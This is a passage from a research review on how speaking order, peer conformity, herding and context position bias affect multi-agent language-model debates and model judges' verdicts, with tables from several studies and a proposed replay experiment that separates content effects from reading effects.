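new view = old view + α × (neighbour's view − old view) + β × (hidden anchor − old view)

"Anchor" here means the agent's own belief, not what somebody else said first, as it does in the philosophical models. If this hidden anchor lies outside the initial range, the group can move outside that range too.

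The equation fitted Llama well. With parameters estimated from two runs of a case, it accounted for 44% of the variance in belief changes in a third run, compared with about 5% for plain averaging. For Qwen it did no better than averaging, and for gpt-oss it did much worse. Pokharel and Dantu note that their positive result comes from one model and that they inferred the anchor from outputs, without observing it inside the model. They also note that the gap between models appears only at the 0.10 threshold. At a threshold of 0.02, all three models left the range in about 75% of runs.

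Even if the hidden-anchor explanation is wrong, averaging doesn't fully describe these agents, because their beliefs can move outside the range of their starting beliefs in a simpler way. Two agents who are each 70% sure, on independent evidence, should both become 84.5% sure when they learn that they agree. This is the arithmetic of the cascade model, and it requires no hidden belief. Copies of one model have much less independent evidence than this assumes, but they may respond to agreement as if it were independent evidence. The exact weights that an averaging model gives to first and later speakers are therefore best treated as illustrations.

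The experiment doesn't test speaking order, because the protocol was simultaneous.

### Herding in a music market

The best evidence that early choices can steer a large population of models comes from *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026). They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which Salganik, Dodds and Watts let people sample and download unfamiliar songs in several parallel markets. Some participants could see how often others had downloaded each song, so an early lead could bring a song more downloads.

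In the new version, each agent saw the titles of 48 AI-generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Agents had different ages, countries and musical tastes, and they acted one at a time. For each of 13 models there were 17 separate "worlds":

- In one world of 1,440 agents, nobody saw earlier recommendations. This gave a measure of each song's intrinsic appeal to that model.
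- In eight worlds of 720 agents, everyone saw the running counts, with titles in random order.
- In another eight worlds of 720, the counts were visible and the most recommended songs came first. Here an agent might favour a song for its place in the list, so the worlds with random order are the cleaner test.

Seeing the counts changed the outcome for every model. Hashemi and colleagues measured the change with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. On average, the models' divergence from their independent choices was about nine times that of people in the original experiment when titles were in random order, and about four times when titles were sorted.

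The parallel worlds also diverged, as expected if chance early recommendations decided which songs became popular. To test this directly, Hashemi and colleagues correlated a song's popularity with its share of recommendations from the first 30 agents in that world and with its appeal in the independent world. The table gives the correlations. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering.

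| | First 30, random order | Intrinsic appeal, random order | First 30, sorted | Intrinsic appeal, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning models | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Non-reasoning models | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.34 |

The first 30 agents, about 4% of a world, predicted the rest better than the 1,440 independent agents did for 12 of the 13 models when the list was in random order (GPT-5 was the exception) and for all 13 when it was sorted. Without social influence, they should have predicted the rest less well because the sample is so small. In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 4B with a sorted list, later choices correlated at 0.998 with early choices and at only 0.118 with intrinsic appeal.

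People also recovered better from a bad start than the models did. In 15 of the 16 human markets, popularity tracked intrinsic appeal more closely in the second half than in the first. For the models, it tracked appeal more closely in some runs and less closely in others, and the average change was about zero when the list was sorted. The models might still have recovered in a longer run.

More capable models herded less. Across the 13 models, scores on a general capability index had a rank correlation of −0.85 with divergence when the list was sorted and −0.55 when it was random. With a sorted list, GPT-5 stayed close to the human level. The results showing herding at many times the human level are therefore due in large part to small and older models, and are weaker evidence about the best current ones. The human comparison is also loose, as Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge, because people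 heard music and downloaded it while the models read lyrics and recommended them.

Before an agent had any evidence of its own, popularity influenced which four songs it read, and an agent can't recommend a good song that it never opened. When agents could choose 12 songs instead of four, herding decreased but the main patterns remained. The mechanism of conformity is neither a textbook cascade nor simple averaging. The task has no right answer, and a running count doesn't show how many of the earlier recommendations were copies, which is what a rational agent would most need to know.

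The agents acted in sequence, and the experiment varied whether they could see earlier choices. It did not move any given agent from an early position to a late one, so the results show that early choices matter collectively but don't measure what one agent gains by going first.

### One wrong peer or four

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, studied one step in such a sequence, in which a model reads its peers' answers and then gives its own. They first had 23 open-weight models answer questions alone, then repeated the questions each model got right, this time with scripted wrong answers from supposed peers. The table shows how often models switched to the peers' answer on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GPQA (hard science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions with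 no options).

| What the peers did | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer gave a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A majority was wrong, one peer was right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four peers gave the same wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| The same, stated with certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| The same, with a brief reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

A single wrong peer had between half and two-thirds of the effect of four, so the first contrary answer had the largest effect, but later ones added to it. Peers were less persuasive when they sounded certain, and giving a reason made them slightly more persuasive or made no difference.

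Models varied widely around these averages. On MMLU, four wrong peers reversed 1.8% of one model's correct answers and 83.7% of another's. More accurate models conformed less (a correlation of −0.64 on MMLU), while size didn't predict conformity. The relation between accuracy and conformity was stronger across the 57 MMLU subjects, at −0.92. A rational agent would behave similarly, because it should take fewer contrary peers to change its mind when its own evidence is weaker.

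Some of the reversed answers were lucky guesses, so models lost little by dropping them. To reduce the number of such guesses, Hussain and Nielbo looked only at answers that models had kept when faced with one wrong peer. Faced with four wrong peers, models still dropped 14.7% of those answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

This experiment varies the number of peers and what they assert, but not the speaking order, because the model under test always answers after its peers. It is still indirectly relevant to order, since in a sequential debate the second speaker sees one answer before its first reply and the fifth sees four.

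Group size may also affect conformity. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents deciding whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. Agents almost never shared a post when 2 of 10 contacts had, but did so far more often when 20 of 100 had, so they were responding to the number of contacts as well as the proportion. If debaters behave similarly, an early answer could have more influence in a larger group even if the same fraction of agents adopts it.

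### The same dilemmas, together and in turn

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* varied speaking order by using the same 1,000 dilemmas in both simultaneous and sequential debates. The models could blame the person who posted the dilemma, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information.

For the simultaneous debates, the study reports revisions as a share of all dilemmas, including those that the models agreed on from the start. Dividing by the share on which the models disagreed at first shows how often each one gave way when it had a reason to:

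| Pair | Disagreed at first | Revised, share of all dilemmas | Revised, share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 33.9% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% | Claude 83%, GPT 9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% | Claude 73%, Gemini 71% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% | GPT 1%, Gemini 89% |

By these figures, GPT-4.1 was the model least likely to change an answer it had already given, doing so in only 9% of its disagreements with Claude. But when it spoke second in a sequential debate, it followed Claude often enough to raise first-round agreement from 66% to almost 90%. This means it adopted Claude's answer in about 70% of the cases where the two would otherwise have disagreed.

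Gemini was easier to influence in both settings. When it spoke second, after either of the other models, about 90% of debates ended in the first round, compared with 53% or 54% when the models gave their verdicts independently.

The study's statistical model estimates separately how strongly each language model tends to repeat its own verdict and to match a peer's. Having given a verdict in the previous round multiplied the odds of giving it again by 8.3 for GPT-4.1, 4.4 for Claude and 2.8 for Gemini. The corresponding figures for matching a peer's verdict in the current round were 9.2, 1.03 and 5.2. Leaving aside general preferences and any earlier exchanges, these estimates imply that when a model's previous verdict conflicts with a peer's current one, GPT-4.1 is nearly balanced between the two, Claude favours its own by about four to one, and Gemini favours its peer's by nearly two to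 one.

Neither theory predicts GPT-4.1's behaviour. In a cascade, an agent that meets one equally reliable peer faces a tie, and under the own-signal rule it would keep its own answer. It would copy the peer 70% of the time only if it thought the peer was better informed. The averaging models let agents trust some speakers more than others, but they don't make an agent less likely to change its view once it has stated it. For GPT-4.1, having already stated an answer seems to matter more than any factor in either theory. Having each agent write down its answer before it reads anyone else's may therefore reduce the influence of early answers.

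That first verdict should come from inside the debate, because the debate instructions can change a model's answer before any peer has spoken. Gemini's independent first-round verdicts matched the ones it gave alone only about 54% of the time. It blamed both sides in about 25% of dilemmas when alone, but in only 6% or 7% in the first round of a debate. Researchers who used the solo verdicts as the baseline would have counted much of that change as conformity to peers whose messages Gemini hadn't yet received.

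## Where a message stands in the context

Speaking order could affect a conversation by changing what the agents write or how the next agent reads it. Experiments that move the same messages to different positions isolate the effect on reading. In some of these experiments, the last messages almost completely determined the answer, but in others position made hardly any difference.

### Putting the right answers last

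The largest effects come from Zhang and colleagues, whose study appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026. In their main experiment, ten copies of a model answer independently, then update their answers after reading the others' solutions. The agents have no roles or personalities, and the solutions carry no names, only the repeated heading "One agent solution". Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of arranging them:

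- *Fixed* keeps the agents in the same sequence throughout, which is the default in this style of debate.
- *Random* shuffles them before each debate.
- *Truth First* puts the agents with correct answers at the beginning.
- *Truth Last* puts them at the end.

The table gives the group's accuracy in the standard debate and with Truth Last for seven of the nine models. In the logical deduction task, models work out the order of several objects from clues. In the geometric shapes task, they identify a shape from a text description. MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems.

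| Model | Logical deduction | Geometric shapes | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.2% → 64.0% | 25.2% → 48.0% | 69.6% → 76.2% |
| GLM-4-Flash | 58.4% → 72.8% | 50.8% → 62.4% | 51.2% → 53.2% |
| GLM-4-FlashX | 60.4% → 70.0% | 49.2% → 62.0% | 53.4% → 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% → 81.8% | 64.8% → 76.0% | 74.4% → 80.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76.0% → 89.6% | 65.2% → 89.6% | 87.2% → 91.8% |
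| qwen-turbo | 82.4% → 91.6% | 58.4% → 64.8% | 78.2% → 80.2% |
| qwen-plus | 94.0% → 94.0% | 65.2% → 69.6% | 79.8% → 80.8% |

Gains were smaller for the other two models. GPT-4o mini gained 3.2 points on logical deduction and 3.8 on geometric shapes, and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gained 2.0 on geometric shapes.

Truth Last can help only on questions where the agents disagree and at least one of them is right. A model that scores 94% probably leaves few such questions, which would explain why qwen-plus gained nothing on logical deduction. On geometric shapes, qwen-plus gained 4.4 points and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gained 24.4, even though both started at 65.2%. The DeepSeek model's independent answers probably varied more, since a vote among several of them was 11.6 points more accurate than a single answer, compared with 2.4 points for qwen-plus.

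No working system could use Truth Last, because it requires the answer in advance, and anyone with the answer key could simply pick a correct solution. The gains measure how strongly the agents respond to the sequence. (Zhang and colleagues also propose a reordering algorithm that uses agreement between agents as a stand-in for correctness.)

Truth Last also changes more than position, because it puts all the correct solutions next to each other. Zhang and colleagues found signs that this grouping has an effect of its own. They measured how far the final answers were spread out using entropy:

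*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of agents giving each answer. The entropy *H* is zero when all ten agree and 0.92 when they split eight, one and one. Truth Last produced the lowest entropy. Truth First made the answers less accurate, but for the 3-billion-parameter model on geometric shapes it brought the agents closer to agreement than the fixed and random sequences did. Placing similar views next to each other may therefore produce agreement wherever they appear in the speaking order, while their position affects which answer the agents agree on.

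At one point Zhang and colleagues write that Truth First significantly outperformed the other arrangements. This looks like a slip, since their figures and table show that Truth Last performed better.

### Eighty messages in two sequences

Zhang and colleagues ran a further test that controls for grouping. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer three logical deduction questions, about antique cars, fruit and books, 400 times each, and selected 40 correct and 40 incorrect solutions per question. They then showed the model either all the correct solutions followed by all the incorrect ones, or the reverse. Both orders have two blocks of equal size, so neither a majority nor grouping can explain a difference between them. They also tried alternating correct and incorrect solutions, and repeated the test with Qwen2.5-3B. Each percentage below is the share of correct answers in 50 runs.

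| Question and model | Wrong solutions last | Right solutions last | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, 7B | 0% | 94% | 56% |
| Fruit, 7B | 4% | 100% | 44% |
| Books, 7B | 2% | 78% | 14% |
| Cars, 3B | 0% | 78% | 42% |
| Fruit, 3B | 18% | 68% | 38% |
| Books, 3B | 12% | 78% | 24% |

The models favored the later block in every case, whether it was right or wrong. Reversing the order of the blocks raised the 7B model's average accuracy from 2% to 91%.

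The second block had this effect before it reached 40 solutions. Zhang and colleagues added its solutions one at a time and recorded the accuracy at each step. On the cars question, the 7B model answered correctly every time after reading 40 right solutions, but only 48% of the time when nine wrong ones followed, making up 18% of the total. On the other two questions, five and ten wrong solutions lowered accuracy to 52%.

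The alternating sequence suggests that a single message can be enough to change the model's answer when there are few messages. On the cars question, the 7B model was right in 100% of runs after one correct solution, 6% after a wrong one followed it, 94% after another correct one and 4% after another wrong one. Accuracy on the books question swung similarly at first, but on the fruit question it was still 78% after one correct and one wrong solution. Nobody tested the first two solutions in the opposite order, so the first wrong solution may simply have been unusually persuasive.

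These results come from only three questions of one type, put to two small models from 2024. A prompt with 80 worked solutions is also very different from an ordinary debate. All 80 agents answered independently, but a reader could mistake a long run of agreeing messages at the end for the conclusion of a discussion.

### Small debates and long histories

The evidence for placement effects is much weaker in ordinary debates with two or three agents. Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*. In their method, CIPHER, debaters exchange numerical vectors instead of words. At each step, a debater sends an average of the vectors for all the words it might have chosen, weighted by their probabilities. They compared this with debate in ordinary language, mostly using two copies of LLaMA2-70B at different sampling temperatures.

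Each debater normally read its opponent's answer first and its own previous answer second. Pham and colleagues swapped the two and found a negligible effect when the debaters had similar temperatures, but sometimes a significant one when the temperatures were far apart. The model they used is now outdated, but the pattern makes sense for any model, because debaters with similar temperatures tend to write similar answers, and swapping two nearly identical texts hardly changes the prompt.

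Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, ran a similar swap on three newer open models of about 8 to 10 billion parameters. Three copies of a model answered independently and then read one another's responses. For a reader that had answered *X* and had a peer that answered *Y*, Batra and colleagues measured

adoption margin = log *p*(*Y*) − log *p*(*X*)

where *p* is the probability that the reader assigns to each answer. They moved the reader's own previous response from after the peers' responses to before them. In a separate manipulation, they exchanged the reader's response and a peer's, so that the label "your own" was attached to the peer's text.

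Changing the label that showed who wrote the response shifted the margin by 0.75 to 1.30, around 40 times as much as moving the response, which shifted it by only 0.02 to 0.03. If a model were evenly split between the two answers, the new label would raise one answer's probability from 50% to between 68% and 79%, while the move would change it by less than one percentage point.

The near-zero position result is an average over both label assignments, and each assignment puts a different answer in the slot that moves. If Batra and colleagues always measured the margin towards the same answer, a preference for later messages would cancel out in that average. They describe moving "the same response", which suggests that they measured the margin towards the text that moved, in which case the result stands. Even then, it applies to prompts with three responses, and a preference for later messages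 might appear only when there are many more.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) found no significant effect of position in much longer contexts. It studied models that judge many items in one conversation, and tested whether their earlier yes-or-no verdicts affect the next one. GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B judged whether 21 pieces of code were ready for use, after a history of 50 verdicts on other code. Five of these verdicts were biased towards "no", and the other 45 were balanced. Compared with judging the code without any history, the probability of a "no" changed by 36 percentage points when the five were at the start, 39 when they were at the end, and 38 when they were spread throughout. The three placements did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.91).

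Temkit concludes that five biased turns have the same effect wherever they appear in the context, but another result in the same study suggests a different reading. After 50 balanced verdicts, with no extra "no" answers, the two models shifted by 30 and 45 points on the same code, an average of 37.5. The five biased verdicts therefore added nothing measurable to the effect of the other 45, so moving them could not make a difference. A companion test with the same models and items also supports this reading, because a history of mostly "no" verdicts made "yes" more likely, which one would not expect if the models were following those verdicts.

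AMEL also differs from a debate because the history consists of the model's own verdicts on other items, while a debater reads competing answers to the question it must answer. The result is weak evidence against the recency effect that Zhang and colleagues found.

### Why transformers weight positions unequally

Language models are usually transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called *attention* lets every token (a word or part of a word) take in information from other tokens. Models that generate text use a *causal mask*, which allows a token to attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the earlier a token appears, the more tokens can attend to it.

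This asymmetry builds up over the layers. Information from an early token can reach the end of the prompt directly, or through any of the tokens in between, and the number of possible routes grows quickly with depth. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) works this out for a simplified transformer, in which each token averages everything visible to it. Let *x* be a position in the prompt, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. After *H* layers, the influence of that position on the final token is

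ρ(*x*) = (ln(1/*x*))^(*H* − 1) ÷ (*H* − 1)!

Even before training, adding layers gives the start of the prompt more influence. With one layer, every position has the same influence, so the first tenth of the prompt has 10% of the total. Integrating the formula gives that tenth 33% with two layers and 80% with four.

Real transformers also have features that favour tokens near the end, where the model predicts the next word. *Residual connections* carry each token's existing information forward and add the result of attention to it, so more of the information stays where it was. Many models also use *positional encodings* that favour nearby tokens. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) prove under certain assumptions that causal masking shifts influence towards the start, while stronger residual connections and such positional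 encodings shift it towards the end. In the models they studied, the combination often produced a U-shape, with more influence at both ends than in the middle. They compared the theory with the measured influence of tokens in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average discrepancy was 0.62 for a theory based on attention alone, and 0.09 when the theory included residual connections whose strength varied by layer.

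Measurements inside trained models also suggest that some of the bias doesn't depend on content. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), the importance of each position in four models stayed stable across different texts and even when the words were scrambled.

Training data can also affect position bias. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) examines models that turn documents into vectors for search, some of which favour the beginning of a document even though they have no causal mask. The researchers trained eight models with different architectures, controlling where the relevant information appeared in the training data, and found that the data determined the direction of the bias. Chat models may learn a similar bias from conversations in which later messages correct earlier ones, though no experiment described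 here has tested that.

In the 80-message test, the first block of 40 solutions almost never prevailed with the 7B model. A U-shape would give that block considerable influence, since it includes one of the two favoured ends, so the result seems to need some explanation beyond architecture.

The size of the bias depends heavily on the model and the task. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. In one experiment, they gave each model 20 documents, one of which contained the answer to a question, and moved that document between five positions. Most models did best when it was at the beginning or the end. In English, the gap between a model's best and worst positions was 6.8 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. With 500 questions at each position, a gap of two points could be mostly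 noise.

In multiple-choice tests, models generally favoured the first option, and the gaps could be large. Given five worked examples, Qwen3-1.7B scored 56.9 points lower when the correct option moved from A to B. The gap for GPT-5.2 was 2.2 points in that test but 20.8 in a Chinese one, so large models can show the bias too.

Li and colleagues also found that reasoning at length before answering nearly removed the bias in DeepSeek-V3.2. The ordinary version had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38% of the 65 questions on which the reasoning version did better at finding the right document. Debaters must also reconcile competing solutions, so the result is encouraging. Yet the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in Zhang and colleagues' table is also a reasoning model, and its accuracy on geometric shapes rose by 24.4 points when the right answers came last. Extended reasoning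 may help only when the model is capable enough, or when the messages disagree in simpler ways.

### Content effects and reading effects

Because speaking order also affects what later agents write, an agent can gain from speaking first even if readers favour whatever comes last.

Suppose that agents A and B each write one message and a third model reads both and decides. Let *Y*(*g*, *d*) be the percentage of debates that end on A's answer, where *g* is the order in which the agents wrote and *d* is the order in which the third model reads. For example, *Y*(AB, BA) is A's success rate when A wrote first but B's message appears first. Three effects follow:

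- The *total effect* of A speaking first is *Y*(AB, AB) − *Y*(BA, BA). Writing order and reading order change together, as they do in a normal debate.
- The *content effect* is *Y*(AB, *d*) − *Y*(BA, *d*). The reading order stays fixed, so any difference comes from what the agents wrote.
- The *reading effect* is *Y*(*g*, AB) − *Y*(*g*, BA). The messages stay fixed, so any difference comes from their sequence. It is positive if readers favour the first message and negative if they favour the last.

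The total effect is the sum of the other two. Adding and subtracting *Y*(BA, AB) shows why:

*Y*(AB, AB) − *Y*(BA, BA) = [*Y*(AB, AB) − *Y*(BA, AB)] + [*Y*(BA, AB) − *Y*(BA, BA)]

The first bracket is a content effect and the second is a reading effect. Using *Y*(AB, BA) as the intermediate term is equally valid but may divide the total slightly differently, so it makes sense to average the two versions.

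A content effect can arise when the second agent adopts the first agent's answer, leaves out an argument it would have made on its own, or uses its message to rebut a point. In the averaging model of anchoring, a system that takes the mean of all statements shows only a content effect, because reordering finished statements doesn't change their mean.

In these terms, the 21-point gain in influence that Xu and colleagues found is a total effect, while Zhang and colleagues measured a reading effect. Both can occur in the same debate if the content effect outweighs the readers' preference for late messages.

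Zhang and colleagues sometimes move from claims about a message's position in the context to claims about speaking order without evidence. They warn that in a simulated court where the plaintiff speaks first and the defendant second, the judge might consistently lean towards the defendant. Their experiments support this only if the two sides' statements are fixed in advance. If the defendant reads the plaintiff's case before replying, the reply may be stronger because it answers that case, or weaker because it accepts the plaintiff's framing. Rearranging independent answers can't show whether either happens.

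### A replay experiment

Separating the two effects requires showing the same messages in an order other than the one in which the agents wrote them. A replay experiment could do this in four steps:

1. For each question, run the exchange once with A writing first and once with B writing first, and save the messages.
2. Show each saved pair to a fresh copy of the deciding model in the order AB, and to another fresh copy in the order BA.
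3. Record how often the deciding model chooses A's answer in each of the four combinations, repeating the readings because outputs vary from run to run.
4. Calculate the effects within each question and average them.

Here is an invented example, showing the percentage of decisions for A's answer:

| | A's message read first | B's message read first |
|---|---|---|
| **A wrote first** | 62% | 74% |
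| **B wrote first** | 36% | 46% |

In a normal debate, the reading order matches the writing order, so we would see only the 62% and 46% cells. The 16-point difference between them is A's total advantage from speaking first.

The content effect is 62 − 36 = 26 points when A's message is read first and 74 − 46 = 28 when B's is, an average of 27. The reading effect is 62 − 74 = −12 points for the messages written with A first and 36 − 46 = −10 for those written with B first, an average of −11. The two averages add up to the total effect, 27 − 11 = 16 points. Readers here favour the last message, but A still benefits from opening because it changes the messages in A's favour. An experimenter who saw only the total might wrongly conclude that the model gives more weight to what it reads first.

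The deciding model should be a fresh copy without an answer of its own, since Batra and colleagues found that whether an answer is the model's own has a much larger effect than position. Each message should keep its speaker's name when it moves. Replies are harder to handle, because any confusion from reading a reply before the message it answers would count as a reading effect. Asking both agents for self-contained messages would help but would make the debate less natural.

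With more agents or rounds, some effects of reading order become part of the content of later messages. A third speaker reads two messages before writing, and their order may influence what it says. This influence would appear as a content effect in the replay because it happened before the final reading. To separate it from other content effects, the experimenter would also have to vary the display order at that earlier turn.

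A system that decides by vote has no separate reader, but the experimenter can replay its last round instead. In the four-round debates of Xu and colleagues, the experimenter would save the first three rounds, rearrange them, and have each agent write its final answer from the rearranged history.

### Which cells the published studies fill

None of the studies covered here fills all four cells:

| Study | How the agents wrote the messages | What the researchers changed | Effect measured |
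|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | One after another, in two orders | Writing and reading order together | Total |
| Zhang and colleagues, one round of debate | Independently | Reading order | Reading |
| Batra and colleagues | Independently | Place of the reader's own response | Reading |
| Pham and colleagues | Independently, then in response to each other | Place of the reader's own response | Reading at first, then a mixture |
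| Temkit | No debate; a prepared history of verdicts | Place of five verdicts | Reading |

Xu and colleagues' experiments belong in the two cells where the writing and reading orders match, assuming their agents read the history in the order it was written. The studies with independent answers belong in another row, because neither A nor B wrote first. These studies can show how readers treat independent answers presented in different orders, but not how they would treat a message and a reply to it.

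Pham and colleagues' test has this mixture because their debates usually had three rounds. Swapping the responses in round two could change what the debaters wrote next, and those messages then went into round three. The same applies to Zhang and colleagues' extension of Truth Last to several rounds, which still outperformed the standard debate.

There are no data for the two conditions in which messages are read in the reverse of the order they were written, so the content effect in Xu and colleagues' debates is unknown. If the position of fixed messages affected their models as little as it appeared to affect Batra and colleagues' models, nearly all of the 21 points would be a content effect. If their models favoured the last message, as Zhang and colleagues' models did, the content effect would be larger than 21 points. It would be smaller only if their models favoured the first message.

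## Order effects on debate verdicts

In many debates, a judge who took no part, either a language model or a person, reads the transcript and picks the winner. The debaters don't have to agree, whereas some of the debates described earlier ended when one agent conceded. The judge has the same role as the separate reader in the replay experiment, so the verdict can show both a content effect and a reading effect.

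Researchers use two easily confused tests. In a *swap test*, the judge reads the same finished arguments in both orders. This measures the reading effect. In a *rerun test*, the debaters repeat the debate with the other side opening, and the judge reads the new transcript. This measures the total effect, plus any difference that arises because a model rarely writes the same argument twice.

Judging a debate "in both orders" can mean swapping the debaters' positions in the same transcript or generating a new debate in the reverse order. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the swap, which suited its debates because the debaters wrote simultaneously. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) built on that work but generated new debates instead. Generating a new debate is the more natural test when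 debaters take turns, because a swap would put replies before the arguments they answer.

### Flip rate and net bias

Suppose a judge reads 100 debates, each in both orders. It picks the same winner both times in 70 debates, whichever side comes first in 20, and whichever side comes second in 10.

| What the judge does | Debates | Verdicts for the side it reads first |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the same winner in both orders | 70 | 70 of 140 |
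| Picks the side it reads first, both times | 20 | 40 of 40 |
| Picks the side it reads second, both times | 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Total | 100 | 110 of 200 |

The *verdict flip rate* is the share of debates in which the winner changes when only the order changes. The *net position bias* is the share that goes to the first position minus the share that goes to the second:

flip rate = (20 + 10) ÷ 100 = 30%

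net first-position bias = (20 − 10) ÷ 100 = 10 percentage points

The net bias can also be calculated from the 200 separate verdicts. The judge chose the first side in 55% of them and the second in 45%, a difference of 10 points. A debate with the same winner in both orders contributes one verdict to each position, so it doesn't affect the difference.

If 15 of the 30 unstable debates had favored the first side and 15 the second, the net bias would have been zero, but the flip rate would still have been 30%. A judge that tosses a coin has no net bias on average, yet it flips about half its verdicts. The flip rate is never lower than the net bias, but a low net bias doesn't rule out a high flip rate. A study that reports only how often a judge picks the first side therefore can't show that order doesn't matter.

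### Swap tests with model judges

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early swap test, which compared chatbot answers rather than debates. GPT-3.5 answered each of 80 questions twice, and three models judged which answer was better, seeing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 was consistent for 65% of the pairs, favoured whichever answer came first for 30%, and favoured whichever came second for 5%. If every inconsistent result counts as a flip, its flip rate was 35% and its net bias towards the first position was 25 percentage points. GPT-3.5 was consistent for 46% of the pairs and Claude v1 for 24%.

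This was a hard test, because both answers came from the same model and some pairs were nearly indistinguishable. Much of Claude v1's apparent position bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A". When Zheng and colleagues renamed the two assistants in the prompt, Claude v1 stopped favouring the first answer (11% of pairs) and leaned towards the second (29%). To handle inconsistent results, they declared a tie unless one answer won in both orders.

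Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, ran a swap test much closer to a debate. The study first appeared in April 2026, and an extended version added this test. They used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented, which suggests that competent lawyers could reasonably disagree. Language models acting as advocates wrote arguments for each party without seeing the other side's. A judge model then read the facts, the legal issue and one argument per party, and named the winner.

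Suttle and Lillis tested order effects by reusing every trial that set GPT-4o against GPT-5.1 as advocates and reversing both the parties and their arguments. They chose this pairing because the two advocates differed most in persuasiveness, which should make a judge more likely to stay with the stronger argument. Even so, the winner changed in 11.2% to 57.8% of trials, depending on the judge. The table shows eight of the 20 judge set-ups. The last two columns are calculated from the two before them, using the arithmetic above.

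| Judge | Flip rate | Verdicts for the first party | Flips towards first | Flips towards second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.2% | 51.3% | 6.9% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17.2% | 50.9% | 9.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 18.1% | 43.5% | 2.6% | 15.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no thinking | 23.3% | 40.9% | 2.6% | 20.7% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 24.1% | 56.9% | 19.0% | 5.2% |
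| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning | 27.2% | 49.6% | 13.2% | 14.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.4% | 35.3% | 3.0% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 57.8% | 51.3% | 30.2% | 27.6% |

GPT-5 nano and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the first party equally often, but GPT-5 nano flipped five times as many verdicts. Mistral Small flipped fewer verdicts than GPT-5 nano, and nearly all its flips favored the second party.

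Suttle and Lillis found that GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning changed its answer 82% of the time when it saw only an argument against the conclusion it had reached on its own. When it saw arguments for both sides, its verdicts depended less on which advocate had written them than those of any other set-up. Suttle and Lillis suggest that weak judges look hard to persuade in two-sided cases because they can't identify the better argument.

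The study probably undercounts the judges with a consistent lean. Suttle and Lillis tested whether the share of verdicts for the first party differed from 50%, and their figures give a significant result for seven set-ups. Their text says eight, but it includes Gemini 3 Pro, whose replacement in this test showed no lean. The test treats the two verdicts on a case as unrelated, so cases where the verdict did not flip dilute the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.057), but the published fractions imply 21 flips in 116 trials, with three going to the first party and 18 to the second. If flips were equally likely to go either way, a split that uneven would occur about 0.15% of the time. Recalculating every set-up this way raises the number with a significant lean from seven to about 12, although the trials come from only 15 cases and are not fully independent.

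Some verdicts would have flipped between runs even if the order had not changed. As a baseline, Suttle and Lillis asked each judge to decide the cases repeatedly with no arguments at all, and recorded how often it gave its usual answer. If that share averages *c* across cases, two runs on the same case should disagree between 1 − *c* and 2*c*(1 − *c*) of the time. The lower figure applies when the instability is confined to a few cases where both answers are equally likely, and the higher one when all cases are equally unstable.

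For Claude Sonnet 4.5, *c* was 97%, so repetition alone should change 3% to 6% of verdicts, far less than the observed 18.1%. For GPT-5 nano, the range is 28% to 40%, also below its flip rate. But for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the range is 8% to 15%, which includes the observed 11.2%. Suttle and Lillis conclude that reversing the order almost always changed more verdicts than this instability did. That conclusion seems too strong for the steadiest judges. Repeating the identical prompt, including the arguments, would have been a better baseline, because two good arguments may turn an easy decision into a close one.

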